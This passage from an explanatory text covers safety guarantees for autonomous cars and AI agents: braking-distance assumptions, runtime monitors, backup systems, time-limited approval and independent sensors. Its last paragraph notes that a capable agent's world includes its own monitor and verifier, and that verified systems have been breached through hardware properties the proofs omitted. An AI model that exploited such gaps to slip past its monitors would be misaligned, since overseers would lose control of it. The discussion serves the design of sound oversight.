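| 4 m/s² | 15.4 metres |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 metres |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 metres |
| Stops instantly | 65.4 metres |

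The last row matters because a car that hits a wall stops almost instantly, and the 8 m/s² bound doesn't cover that. Someone has to decide which events are too rare to include. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic situations, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and calls this desirable for safety guarantees. But it uses distances closer to the physical limit to find the hardest situations a car could still survive.

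*Runtime monitoring* checks the model's assumptions while the system is working. A car could measure its deceleration each time it brakes gently on a slippery road. If it can manage only 3 m/s², it can increase its gap to 58.8 metres before an emergency stop is needed. When a monitor finds that the model no longer applies, a backup system has to take over. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the backup can't simply switch off a moving car, so it must bring the car to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it stops unless it passes verification again; the shorter the period, the less the verifier has to prove.

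A monitor needs information that doesn't depend on the part it is checking. If the camera misses a vehicle, a monitor that uses the same camera will miss it as well. If a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same vehicle only once in a million times. Heavy snow could affect both at once, and they would then miss the same vehicle more often than that.

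For a capable agent, the world that the proof describes also includes the monitor and the verifier. The guarantee assumes that every output goes through the verifier and that the computer runs the verified program as written. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out. A monitor can also react only after something has contradicted the model. That is soon enough for a robot that discovers on an empty floor that its brakes are weak, but not for an agent whose first unexpected action does permanent damage.
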